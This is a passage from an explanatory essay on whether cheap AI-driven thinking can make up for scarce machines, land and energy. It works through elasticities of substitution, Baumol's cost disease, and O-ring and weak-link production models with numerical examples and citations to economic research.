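# Can Unlimited Cognitive Labor Make Up for Scarce Machines, Land and Energy?

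## What does it mean for thinking to substitute for machines?

Economists describe production as combining inputs, such as workers, machines, land and energy, to make goods and services. Often one input can stand in for another. A farmer with little land can use more fertilizer on it, and a warehouse that finds staff expensive can buy forklifts. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932, Joan Robinson arrived at it independently a year later, and economists have mostly applied it to capital and labor. If AI makes thinking very cheap while machines, land and energy stay scarce, how far thinking can make up for that scarcity will depend largely on the elasticity between thinking and these physical inputs.

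AI researchers and company heads expect AI to have large effects on growth within decades or even years, while some economists forecast that it will raise output in 2040 by a few percent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of this gap to production bottlenecks, steps or inputs that hold back everything else, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth.

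### A factory with a million planners

Suppose a factory that stamps metal parts gains a million competent planners overnight. They work for free, think and communicate through computers, and never touch anything. The factory gains no presses, floor space or manual workers. How much more does it make?

More planners can get somewhat more out of the same presses. Suppose the presses run 60 hours in every 100, because of changeovers, breakdowns and late deliveries, and one part in ten is scrap. Eliminating every idle hour and every faulty part would multiply output by 1/(0.6 × 0.9), or about 1.85. A few dozen planners would probably find most of that gain. Once the presses turn out good parts around the clock, hundreds of thousands more planners could not raise output further. Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply this reasoning to car production in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the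 Future of Work*. Smarter controllers raise throughput and cut scrap, up to the limits of mechanics, safety and the balance of the line. They borrow the word "effector" from robotics and neuroscience for anything physical that changes the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. They argue that intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, and that once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing.

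The figure of 1.85 assumes that the factory keeps making the same part in the same way. But the planners might redesign the part so that it needs two strokes of the press instead of five, or find a more valuable product for the same presses to make. Gains of that kind are much harder to limit, and much of the disagreement about substitution is about how large they can be.

Extra planning can achieve more in a laboratory. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of a very capable AI that have no bodies but can direct people and operate existing equipment through a computer. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects the physical world to slow them down, since cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to be done in sequence. But he also thinks that certain discoveries depend heavily on cleverness. Biologists had known since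 the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. This example has the benefit of hindsight, and nobody knows how many other bacterial oddities would have led nowhere if studied as closely. It is still a fair example of a laboratory that had the equipment but lacked the idea.

Cognitive labor is the work of thinking and communicating that a person or an AI could do through a computer. Physical capital means the machines, buildings, vehicles, robots and computer hardware that an economy produces and wears out. A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. In the stamping factory, the millionth planner is as competent as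 the first but has a marginal product close to zero. Amodei makes the same point with an air force that is out of planes and hires more pilots.

Computer hardware falls on the physical side of this division, and real AI systems need chips and electricity. For this reason, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, count computing power and robots as physical capital. They expect this capital to become the scarce input once AI can do all cognitive work. The factory example ignores the hardware and electricity its free planners would need in order to isolate what the thinking itself adds.

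### Thinking is only part of labor

Most economic data count physical and cognitive labor in a single category, which includes both a crane operator's manual work and an engineer's calculations. A million planners working at screens would add cognitive labor but no physical labor.

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, try to separate cognitive from manual labor in the United States. Using a government-backed database that scores almost 1,000 occupations by what the work involves, they split each occupation into a manual and a cognitive part and weighted the results by hours worked. Cognitive work made up about 64 percent of labor input in 2019, six percentage points more than in 1968. They describe the split as conservative. It uses a single snapshot of what each job involves, so it does not capture jobs becoming more cognitive over those fifty years.

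Kording and Marinescu instead classify surgery, classroom teaching and live courtroom advocacy as physical work, however much thought they take, because somebody has to be in the room. That definition suits the planners' situation better. It also shows that physical work's share of the economy depends on how it is defined and measured. Manual occupations alone account for about 30 percent of US earnings but 44 percent of employment, and including jobs like surgery would raise both figures.

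The distinction between manual and cognitive labor matters because machines replace manual labor more easily than they replace thought. A forklift replaces people who lift, but someone still has to decide where the pallets go. Growiec and colleagues build their framework on this difference. They group machines and physical labor as "hardware", or brawn, and human thought and computer programs as "software", or brains. Inputs within each group can replace one another, but there is little substitution between the groups because every product requires both physical action and instructions for it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) uses four separate inputs (cognitive labor, manual labor, traditional capital and AI) and makes a similar assumption, that traditional capital complements cognitive labor more strongly than manual labor.

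If that is right, any estimate of how well "labor" replaces capital combines physical work with thinking, and probably overstates how well thinking alone can replace capital.

### The elasticity and the formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose an hour of thinking becomes one percent cheaper relative to an hour of machine time. If firms then use half a percent more thinking per machine hour, σ is 0.5. They spend less on thinking relative to machines than before, because the price fell by more than the quantity rose. If they use two percent more thinking per machine hour, σ is 2 and they spend a larger share of their budget on thinking.

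Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. These terms are a little misleading, because complements in this sense can still replace each other to a degree. For example, the planners in the stamping factory replaced extra presses for a while by filling the existing presses' idle hours.

To get from σ to quantities of output, economists commonly use the CES production function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution. It has the same σ at every mix of inputs:

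Y = (aK^r + (1−a)C^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, K is physical capital and C is cognitive labor. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much capital matters at the starting point. When σ is 0, output equals the smaller of K and C, as with left and right shoes, and surplus thinking adds nothing. When σ is between 0 and 1, r is negative, so C^r shrinks toward zero as C grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by the capital term. When σ is 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a × C^(1−a), in which more thinking always raises output, but by less each time. When σ is above 1, thinking could produce some output without any machines.

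Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (a = 0.5) and both start at 1, so output is also 1. Cognitive labor then rises tenfold, and then without limit, while machines stay at 1.

| σ | Output, ten times the thinking | Output, unlimited thinking | Capital's cost share, ten times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit | 50% |
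| 2 | 4.33 | no limit | 24% |

With σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase in thinking yields nearly all the output that an infinite increase would. Even at σ = 2, where thinking and physical inputs count as substitutes, ten times the thinking yields only a little more than four times the output. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 in their main simulations. They took that value from estimates for capital and labor in US manufacturing, because no direct measurement exists for thinking and physical inputs. In the equal-weights example, a σ of 0.6 would multiply output by 2.11 with ten times the thinking and by 2.83 with unlimited thinking.

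The last column shows cost shares, the fractions of total spending that go to each input. If firms pay each input its marginal product, capital's share in the CES formula is a(K/Y)^r. At σ = 0.5, an extra unit of thinking adds 0.5 to output at the start and about 0.017 after the tenfold increase. Ten units of thinking together then earn about a third of what one unit earned before, and capital's share rises from 50 to 91 percent. When inputs are complements, spending shifts toward the scarce one. Computing is a familiar example. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay on the growth effects of AI, notes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

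Cost shares also suggest a realistic weight for capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share in the US private business sector at 0.35 in 1950 and 0.42 in 2023. With a weight of 0.42 and σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking would multiply output by about 2.4. But that counts all labor as cognitive. If a little over a third of labor is manual, as the 64 percent estimate for cognitive work implies, then manual labor and machines together have a weight of about 0.63, and the multiple drops to 1.6. This arithmetic is rough because it mixes two datasets and treats manual labor and machines as a single input. Still, how we define thinking affects the result about as much as a sizable change in σ would.

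### Three questions that look like one

The table shows how much the level of output rises if the stock of machines stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend holding it fixed because US capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, which is practically stationary compared with AI prices that halve every six months or so. That seems fair over two or three years, but growth of 3.4 percent a year multiplies the capital stock by 2.7 over thirty years.

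Long-run growth also depends on how many more machines an economy can build. Presses, robots and chips are reproducible inputs, meaning that an economy can make more of them by investing part of its output, and a factory with free planners and too few presses has good reason to buy more presses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models thinking and physical action as complements throughout. If machines can take over all the work, long-run growth in that model follows the build-up of computing hardware and robots. If some cognitive tasks still need people, their work limits what the rest can produce. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 between tasks, the individual steps of production, and growth in their simulated economy either fades to a slow rate or explodes, depending on whether machines eventually perform every task. It is therefore consistent to believe that a million planners would add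 only a third to a factory's output this year and that the economy could become enormous, although people who argue about "the bottleneck" often defend one of these beliefs against the other.

The last question is whether any input is permanently fixed. Investment cannot add to a fixed input, and land area is the standard example. In Growiec and colleagues' account, farming before industry relied on land and muscle alone, so output per worker had an upper limit that no amount of knowledge could have raised. Engines removed that limit. Amodei expects that intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around many present-day limits, except the laws of physics. The hardware–software framework does not address limits on energy and raw materials, because Growiec and colleagues assume that both are too cheap and abundant ever to become a bottleneck.

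## What is Baumol's cost disease, and has it slowed growth?

The stamping factory could not put its planners to work on the presses, but in a whole economy people can move from activities where productivity rises quickly to ones where it rises slowly. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) works out what happens when they do. William Baumol wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money, even under reforming mayors who had expected to find plenty of waste to cut. He argued that productivity rises very slowly in many city services, while the wages cities have to pay keep up with productivity elsewhere.

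Cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's. In the model, productivity grows at different rates because labor plays different roles. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how much labor went into it, so its maker can cut the labor year after year. In teaching or live music, the labor is much of what the customer is paying for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to use less.

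### Two goods and one wage

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who either give lessons or make air conditioners. At the start, one worker produces one unit of either in a year. Productivity in lessons never changes, but in air conditioners it grows at a steady rate r, here 3 percent a year, so after t years a worker makes e^(rt) units a year. Workers can change jobs, so both jobs pay the same wage, W. Baumol ignores every cost except wages.

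A unit of lessons then costs W and an air conditioner costs W/e^(rt). The ratio is e^(rt), so the cost of lessons relative to air conditioners grows without limit. This result doesn't depend on demand or the general level of wages, provided that both activities pay the same wage.

For growth to slow, we must also assume that the two outputs stay in a constant ratio. The ratio might hold because customers insist on having both, or because a government subsidizes lessons to keep up the supply. In this example, the economy always produces one unit of lessons per air conditioner. As fewer workers are needed to make air conditioners, the rest move into teaching. Teaching's share of the workforce is e^(rt)/(1+e^(rt)), and total output grows at a rate of r/(1+e^(rt)).

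| Year | Cost of a unit of lessons, in air conditioners | Workers teaching | Output of each good | Annual growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 68 | 68 | 0.96% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 82 | 82 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 20 | 95 | 95 | 0.14% |

After a century, workers who make air conditioners are 20 times as productive, but total output has not quite doubled. Growth falls toward zero because productivity in lessons doesn't grow. If it grew by half a percent a year, total growth would fall toward half a percent instead. A Baumol bottleneck is a limit like this one, which necessary but slowly improving activities place on the whole economy.

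If people instead always spend half their income on each good (σ = 1), half the workers stay in each activity, and the output of air conditioners rises twentyfold over the century. Total growth, weighting each good's growth by its share of spending, stays at 1.5 percent forever. When σ is below 1, so that the goods are complements, spending and workers still shift toward lessons and growth fades, although the ratio of outputs need not stay constant. When σ is above 1, spending and workers shift toward air conditioners and growth rises toward 3 percent.

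Demand depends on income as well as price, since richer people may want more schooling even as it gets more expensive. Baumol expected higher education to take up a growing share of income for both reasons. He thought theaters, fine restaurants and hand-made furniture, which people can more easily do without, would shrink into luxuries or be left to amateurs.

In Baumol's model, both sectors sell to consumers, but many services are sold to other firms. Nicholas Oulton argued in *Must the growth rate decline?* (2001) that a shift toward an industry whose productivity grows slowly can speed up growth if that industry supplies other producers. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review article, discusses how sales to other firms change the model.

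Suppose consumers buy only cars, and carmakers buy accounting from outside firms. Each year carmakers produce 2 percent more from the same inputs, and accountants produce 0.5 percent more. Total productivity then grows by 2 percent plus 0.5 percent times the ratio of accounting sales to car sales. If more outsourcing raises that ratio from 0.2 to 0.6, growth rises from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. The accountants' small improvement adds to the carmakers' larger one, whereas in Baumol's model workers who move into teaching leave the industry that is improving. Outsourcing raises growth only if accountants improve at least a little.

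### How large the drag has been

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industry data for 1948–2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi extended the test to 2019, using 63 industries, in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2022). They calculated how fast US productivity would have grown if each industry's productivity had grown at its actual rate but its share of the economy had stayed where it was around 1950.

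Their main measure is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It grew by 0.57 percent a year between 1949 and 2019 and would have grown by 0.81 percent if the mix of industries had not changed. Without that drag of 0.24 percentage points a year, productivity would have been 18 percent higher by 2019. The drag on labor productivity was 0.16 points a year.

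Nordhaus's estimates ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 points, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues say their estimates are lower partly because the drag was fairly weak in the years after his data end, and partly because they adjust hours of work for workers' skills. Nordhaus also compared the early mix of industries with the final one, which tends to give a larger effect than comparing it with the actual mix year by year.

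The drag on total factor productivity peaked at 0.48 percentage points in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s, rather than growing steadily as the two-good example would suggest. Still, the changing mix of industries seems to explain about a third of the postwar productivity slowdown. US productivity growth was 0.9 points a year higher in 1947–1967 than in 1987–2007, according to CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown*. Between roughly the same two periods, the drag on labor productivity grew by about 0.3 points in Duernecker and colleagues' figures by decade.

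Oulton's exception complicates these estimates. Duernecker and colleagues measure each industry by its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A carmaker that outsources its accounting has less value added, so the same improvement in carmaking counts as faster productivity growth. Calculating growth as if carmakers still had their old, larger share of the economy therefore exaggerates the lost growth. The problem is probably modest for hospitals and schools, which mostly serve households, but it could matter for legal and computer services.

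Baumol also believed that the technology of an activity largely determines whether its productivity can keep rising, but the data only partly support this. He described retailing as an activity with roughly constant productivity, yet labor productivity in US retailing grew by 2.1 percent a year after 1947, faster than in the economy as a whole. It grew by about 1.5 percent a year even in the performing arts, which the statistics combine with spectator sports and museums. Education (0.65 percent) and hospitals (0.1 percent) fit his description better, though statisticians may have missed improvements in quality. Of the 37 service industries in the data, 15 switched between above-average and below-average growth from the first half of the period to the second. Slow productivity growth in the past is therefore an imperfect guide to how an activity will respond to AI.

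### Why the future drag may be smaller

Duernecker and colleagues expect the changing mix of industries to slow US growth less over the next seventy years than it did over the last seventy. Goods fell from 45 percent of the economy in 1947 to 20 percent in 2019, so most of the shift from goods to services has already happened. The effect on growth now depends on whether services with slow productivity growth displace those with fast productivity growth, such as telecommunications and wholesale trade.

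In their model, that does not happen. They estimate σ at about 0.27 between goods and services, making them strong complements, and about 1.03 between fast- and slow-improving services, making those very weak substitutes. People shift toward slow-improving services as incomes rise and away from them as their prices rise, and the two effects nearly cancel. If each sector keeps improving at its average pace since 1979, annual labor productivity growth falls from 0.99 percent in 2019–2039 to 0.89 percent in 2069–2089. In a harsher scenario, which uses growth rates since 1999 and assumes that slow-improving services stop improving altogether, growth falls only from 0.73 to 0.65 percent.

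The estimate of 1.03 is very close to 1, and a version with σ at exactly 1 fits the national data almost as well. Duernecker and colleagues prefer the higher value because household spending records from 1999 to 2015 also suggest that the two kinds of service are substitutes. Either value is evidence against stagnant services taking over the economy, which would require the two kinds of service to be complements or people's taste for stagnant services to grow faster than it has.

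Europe may fare worse. *Deindustrialization, Structural Change and the European Productivity Dilemma* (Duernecker, 2024) finds that the shift toward services contributed significantly to slower growth in fourteen EU countries, and projects that growth will decline further as stagnant sectors expand.

All these projections extend past rates of improvement, but AI could make some services improve several times faster than any have before. With σ near 1 between types of service, the fast-improving ones would keep roughly their share of spending and raise total growth. However, these elasticities describe what households buy, and producers may have less room to substitute. A factory still needs a press to stamp parts, even if a household will replace a night at the theater with a streaming subscription.

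### Automation with a steady capital share

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied cost disease to the production process, where firms choose between people and machines. Machines have been taking over tasks for about two centuries, and a simple model of automation predicts that this would raise both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. They started by asking why both were instead fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

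In their model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. People perform each task until machines take it over. If σ is 0.5, capital's income divided by labor's income equals (β/(1−β))² × L/K, where β is the automated fraction of tasks, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. Automating more tasks raises this ratio, but adding more machines per worker lowers it, because the price of the automated tasks' output falls faster than its quantity grows.

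The two effects can cancel. Suppose machines do half the tasks and there are two machines per worker, in some convenient unit. Capital then earns half as much as labor, or a third of all income. If machines later do three quarters of the tasks and there are 18 per worker, capital still earns a third, although output per worker has quadrupled. People earn two thirds of the income while doing only a quarter of the tasks, because those tasks are what Aghion and colleagues call "essential and yet hard to improve."

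Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. The economy grows because a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor. Old industries shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, while newly automated ones take their place.

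This steady path is fragile, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that automation is the only kind of technical progress, so machines take over new tasks but never get better at old ones. If machines improve, growth stays steady only if the improvement exactly offsets automation's effect on capital's share. If automation runs too fast relative to investment, capital's share can climb to 100 percent. In a second simulation, where general technology improves by 2 percent a year, holding capital's share constant makes growth accelerate.

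They come closest to recent US experience when they alternate thirty-year periods of automation with thirty-year periods without any. The exercise is stylized and its settings are adjustable, so the resemblance is suggestive at best. But the model does show that a century of steady growth is compatible with both heavy automation and strong bottlenecks. It also shows that a stable capital share is poor evidence of how close machines are to doing everything, since the share can be a third whether they do half the tasks or nearly all of them.

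### Computers as a test

Computing is the best precedent for an input that becomes extraordinarily cheap. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US private business income going to computer capital rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0 percent. Businesses use vastly more computing power than in 2000 but pay a smaller share of their income for it. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1, because the share should have risen if computers and other inputs were substitutes.

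The direction of the change supports them, but its size may not. Suppose, for illustration, that computing became a hundred times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use between tasks, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent. A drop to 3.0 percent corresponds to a σ of about 0.9.

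Firms probably kept finding new tasks for computers, which pushed computers' share up while falling prices pushed it down. The same two opposing effects appear in Aghion and colleagues' model. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s even though computing was getting cheaper. Jones and Tonetti accept the general point, since they note that the measured elasticity between capital and labor exceeds the elasticity between tasks, σ, when automation can spread.

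If computers' uses had stayed fixed, adding more computing power would probably have achieved little after a while, much as the millionth planner adds little to the stamping factory. Over decades, though, new uses did a lot to offset the bottleneck. An estimate of AI's effect over two years should therefore lean toward the low elasticity, and an estimate over thirty years should probably use a higher one.

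### Slow growth in a much richer economy

An economy can become immensely richer before cost disease slows its growth to zero. Some people therefore err when they conclude from cost disease that AI cannot change the economy very much. Cost disease affects the rate of growth, but living standards depend on how much the economy has already grown. Growth statistics weight each good by its current share of spending, so a good that becomes almost free ends up with almost no weight, however plentiful it is.

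In the example of lessons and air conditioners, suppose people at first spend half their income on each, and air conditioners then become so productive to make that they cost practically nothing. Almost everyone ends up teaching. In a CES economy, real income rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)) in total. It doubles if σ is 0, quadruples if σ is 0.5, and rises about a thousandfold if σ is 0.9. Growth eventually falls to zero in all three cases, so we can't tell from the final growth rate which case we are in.

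The gain also depends on how much of the economy is stagnant at the start. If lessons initially take 80 percent of spending, the three multiples shrink to 1.25, about 1.6 and about 9. So slow growth can accompany radical gains, but that does not mean the gains will be radical. Showing that they will be requires evidence that AI will reach most of what people spend money on, or that people can replace much of the rest.

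In this example, cumulative growth captures the whole gain if statisticians measure prices correctly. In practice they miss some new goods and some improvements in quality. Lighting is the standard case. Its cost fell enormously over two centuries, and conventional price indexes missed most of the fall. If AI produces many such improvements, income statistics will understate how much better off people are.

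Elasticities can also change, because the reward for inventing a substitute grows as a stagnant service gets more expensive. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, his favorite example, with spectacular gains in productivity. A half-hour horn quintet still takes its five players two and a half hours of labor in total, but a recording can reach millions of people at almost no extra cost. Software could plausibly do the same for many lessons, though it is much harder to see how it could substitute for a house.

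## Does the slowest or worst step set the pace of the whole?

In Baumol's model the bottleneck is a whole industry, such as teaching. A single product can have a bottleneck too, since most products take many steps and all of them have to go reasonably well. Economists describe this with O-ring models, which deal with how well people perform each step, and weak-link models, which deal with how much of each step they can do. People who argue about AI often use the two interchangeably, but the models imply different gains from better thinking if the physical steps don't change.

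### One bad step in ten

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded because it launched in cold weather and one kind of component, the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, malfunctioned. Kremer (1993) argued in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* that a lot of ordinary production works the same way. Slightly flawed garments sell at half price, and a company with a good product can fail because of bad marketing.

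A product in Kremer's model takes n tasks. The quality of a task, q, is the fraction of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a given worker has done it. A brake fitter with a q of 0.95 might ruin one car in twenty, or might take 5 percent off the value of every car. In both cases the qualities of the tasks multiply:

Y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is the amount of capital, α is the share of income that goes to its owners, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

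Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each with a quality of 99 percent. It keeps 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, of its full value. If the quality of one task drops to 50 percent, the product keeps only 46 percent. Perfecting the other nine would raise that to 50 percent, while restoring the bad one would bring it back to about 90 percent.

The bad task is a strict bottleneck only if the nine other tasks are already done well. If their quality were only 80 percent each, the product would keep less than 7 percent of its value. Perfecting them would again raise that to 50 percent, now a more than sevenfold gain, without any improvement in the bad task. So in this kind of production, the benefit of better thinking depends on how badly people do the thinking now.

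The model also assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones, just as a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones. This matters for AI because a vast supply of cheap thinking might be mostly mediocre. If a thousand planners in the stamping factory each produced a poor design for a new part, the factory would still lack a good one.

But many attempts can make up for low quality if the good ones are easy to pick out. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being right, twenty attempts have an 88 percent chance of including at least one right answer. Kremer's assumption therefore fits tasks where checking is difficult or comes too late, but it fits poorly where mistakes are easy to spot and the worker can try again.

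### Why good workers end up together

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task adds more value when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality from 90 to 95 percent adds 4.6 percent of the product's full value if the other nine tasks are at 99 percent, but only 0.7 percent if they are at 80 percent. The gain from a given improvement is proportional to the other tasks' qualities multiplied together.

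This leads skilled workers to cluster in the same firms. Suppose a product takes two tasks and there are four workers, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with a quality of 0.6. If two firms each hire one worker of each quality, each firm produces 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If workers of the same quality pair up, one firm produces 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for a total of 1.17. The difference is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and it is positive whenever the two skill levels differ.

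Competition for workers is enough to produce this sorting. A firm that already employs one 0.9 worker gains 0.27 by hiring a second 0.9 worker instead of a 0.6 worker. A firm that employs a 0.6 worker would gain only 0.18 from the same choice, so the first firm outbids it.

Skilled teams also waste less machine time, so it is worthwhile to give them more machines. Small differences in skill therefore cause large differences in pay. With ten tasks and a capital share of one third, wages rise with the fifteenth power of quality, so workers with a quality of 0.99 earn about 86 percent more than workers with a quality of 0.95.

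Kremer offered this as a partial explanation for why incomes differ so much between countries, and why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks. He acknowledged that the evidence is indirect, since each pattern could have other causes.

Multiplication also affects how hard people try to remove a bottleneck. In one of Kremer's examples, the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting falls by half throughout an economy. Output drops by 75 percent, and so does the reward for skill in every other task. People then invest less in training, and output falls further.

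AI could set off the same process in reverse. If it made the thinking steps nearly perfect, firms would gain more from improving their remaining steps and would presumably spend more on them. McDonald's did something like this in Russia, where it could not buy good enough beef and so arranged its own production. A firm has a harder time fixing the power supply, the police or the roads. Kremer doubted that markets would remove such bottlenecks by themselves.

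### Weak links are a kind of average

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, started from the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but let the strength of the weakest link's effect on output vary. A sock factory needs knitting machines, spare parts, thread, electricity and someone who knows how to make socks. Plenty of one input helps little if another is missing, but a shortage of spare parts need not stop production entirely.

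Jones combined such inputs with the CES formula. For n inputs of equal importance, it is:

Y = ((z₁^r + z₂^r + … + zₙ^r)/n)^(1/r), with r = (σ−1)/σ

Each z is the quantity of one input or task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. This formula is called the power mean. The lower σ is, the more weight it puts on whatever the firm has least of. It gives the geometric mean when σ is 1 and the harmonic mean when σ is 0.5, and it approaches the smallest of the quantities as σ approaches 0.

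Suppose all ten tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. Nine then increase tenfold, and later without limit, while the tenth stays at 1.

| σ | Kind of average | Output, nine tasks up tenfold | Output, nine tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Between minimum and harmonic | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 | Geometric | 7.9 | no limit |

If σ is 0.3, a task that made up a tenth of the work at the start can therefore hold output to less than three times its original level. If σ is 0.5, the limit is ten times. Jones thought it plausible that σ is below 1 for inputs like electricity, transport and raw materials, which cannot easily replace one another.

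An O-ring task done at 50 percent quality halves the value of the product, however well the other tasks are done. In a weak-link process, a lagging task does more damage the further the other tasks get ahead of it. Better thinking in an O-ring process therefore raises output in proportion until quality reaches 100 percent. The quantity of thinking in a weak-link process can grow forever, but further increases eventually add almost nothing to output.

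Kremer's model also limits quantity, though this gets less attention. Every car needs somebody to fit the brakes, and a firm can copy its production line only if it can staff every task on the new one. If each line takes one brake fitter, a million planners and ten fitters can run at most ten lines. Jones therefore described Kremer's approach as the extreme case, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. The number of cars is limited by whichever task can be staffed on the fewest lines, while the value of each car depends on the quality of work at every task, multiplied together.

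Jones found the effects of weak links hard to measure and often smaller than one might expect, because firms find ways around a shortage. He thought rich countries had enough of these workarounds that a single problem seldom ruins a project, but that in poor countries it often does.

His other mechanism, links between industries, proved large and easier to measure. Expensive electricity raises costs in banking and construction, which makes dams harder to finance and build, which keeps electricity expensive. The goods and services that firms buy from one another make up about half the value of what they produce. With typical parameter values, doubling productivity in every industry eventually raises income about 2.8-fold if only the build-up of capital amplifies the gain, and eightfold if purchases between firms amplify it too.

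If thinking makes a widely used input such as software or engineering design cheaper, the savings spread through the industries that buy it and partly come back to the industry that made it. The costs of an electricity shortage would spread in the same way and could offset the gains from AI.

### What people do with the time that machines save

A worker usually does several tasks, and when a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added this effect, which they call the "focus" mechanism, to Kremer's model. In their version, each worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, and machines can take over tasks at a given quality.

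Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and spending h hours on a task gives it a quality of h/(h+1). If the worker spends two hours on each task, each has a quality of 67 percent. A flawless product is worth 100, and a machine that does one task perfectly costs 20.

| Tasks done by machines | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of product | Value minus cost of machines |
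|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 67% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 38 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 64 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 89 | 29 |
| 4 | – | – | 100 | 20 |

A firm that considers one machine at a time will buy none, because the first one lowers the remaining value from 20 to 18. But buying three together raises it to 29, because each machine makes good work on the other tasks more valuable and gives the worker more time to do it. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may therefore have to automate tasks in bundles, and that automation can come in sudden jumps even if the machines improve smoothly.

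They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. In the example, the worker with three machines does a single task, but the product is worth nothing without it. More money is left over than before, and the worker is in a good position to ask for some of it. This assumes the worker would be hard to replace.

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs use exposure indexes, which score the tasks in an occupation by whether AI could do them and add up the scores. The worker with three machines has an exposure of 75 percent but now turns out a product worth more than four times as much, so the score need not mean that three quarters of the job will disappear. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indexes overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks are complements. But the number of jobs still depends on demand. If customers want neither more of the product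 nor a better one, fewer workers may be enough.

The last task can also be automated quickly. If the price of a machine falls from 20 to 10, the firm has 60 left after paying for four machines and 59 after paying for three, so replacing the worker is slightly more profitable even before counting the saved wages. The worker's income could rise through three rounds of automation before the fourth eliminates the job. An exposure index would show that last change, from 75 to 100 percent, as just another 25-point increase.

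Gans and Goldfarb's argument is theoretical, but there is some evidence that adding up tasks misses the importance of how they are arranged. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that the steps AI carries out tend to occur in unbroken chains, and that AI does fewer of the steps it could do when they are scattered through a job. A likely reason is that each handover between person and AI takes time for instructions and checking. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can therefore differ a lot in how much of the work AI does.

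### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientific research is a useful test here because AI has made much of the thinking easier, while many experiments still need a laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

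Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

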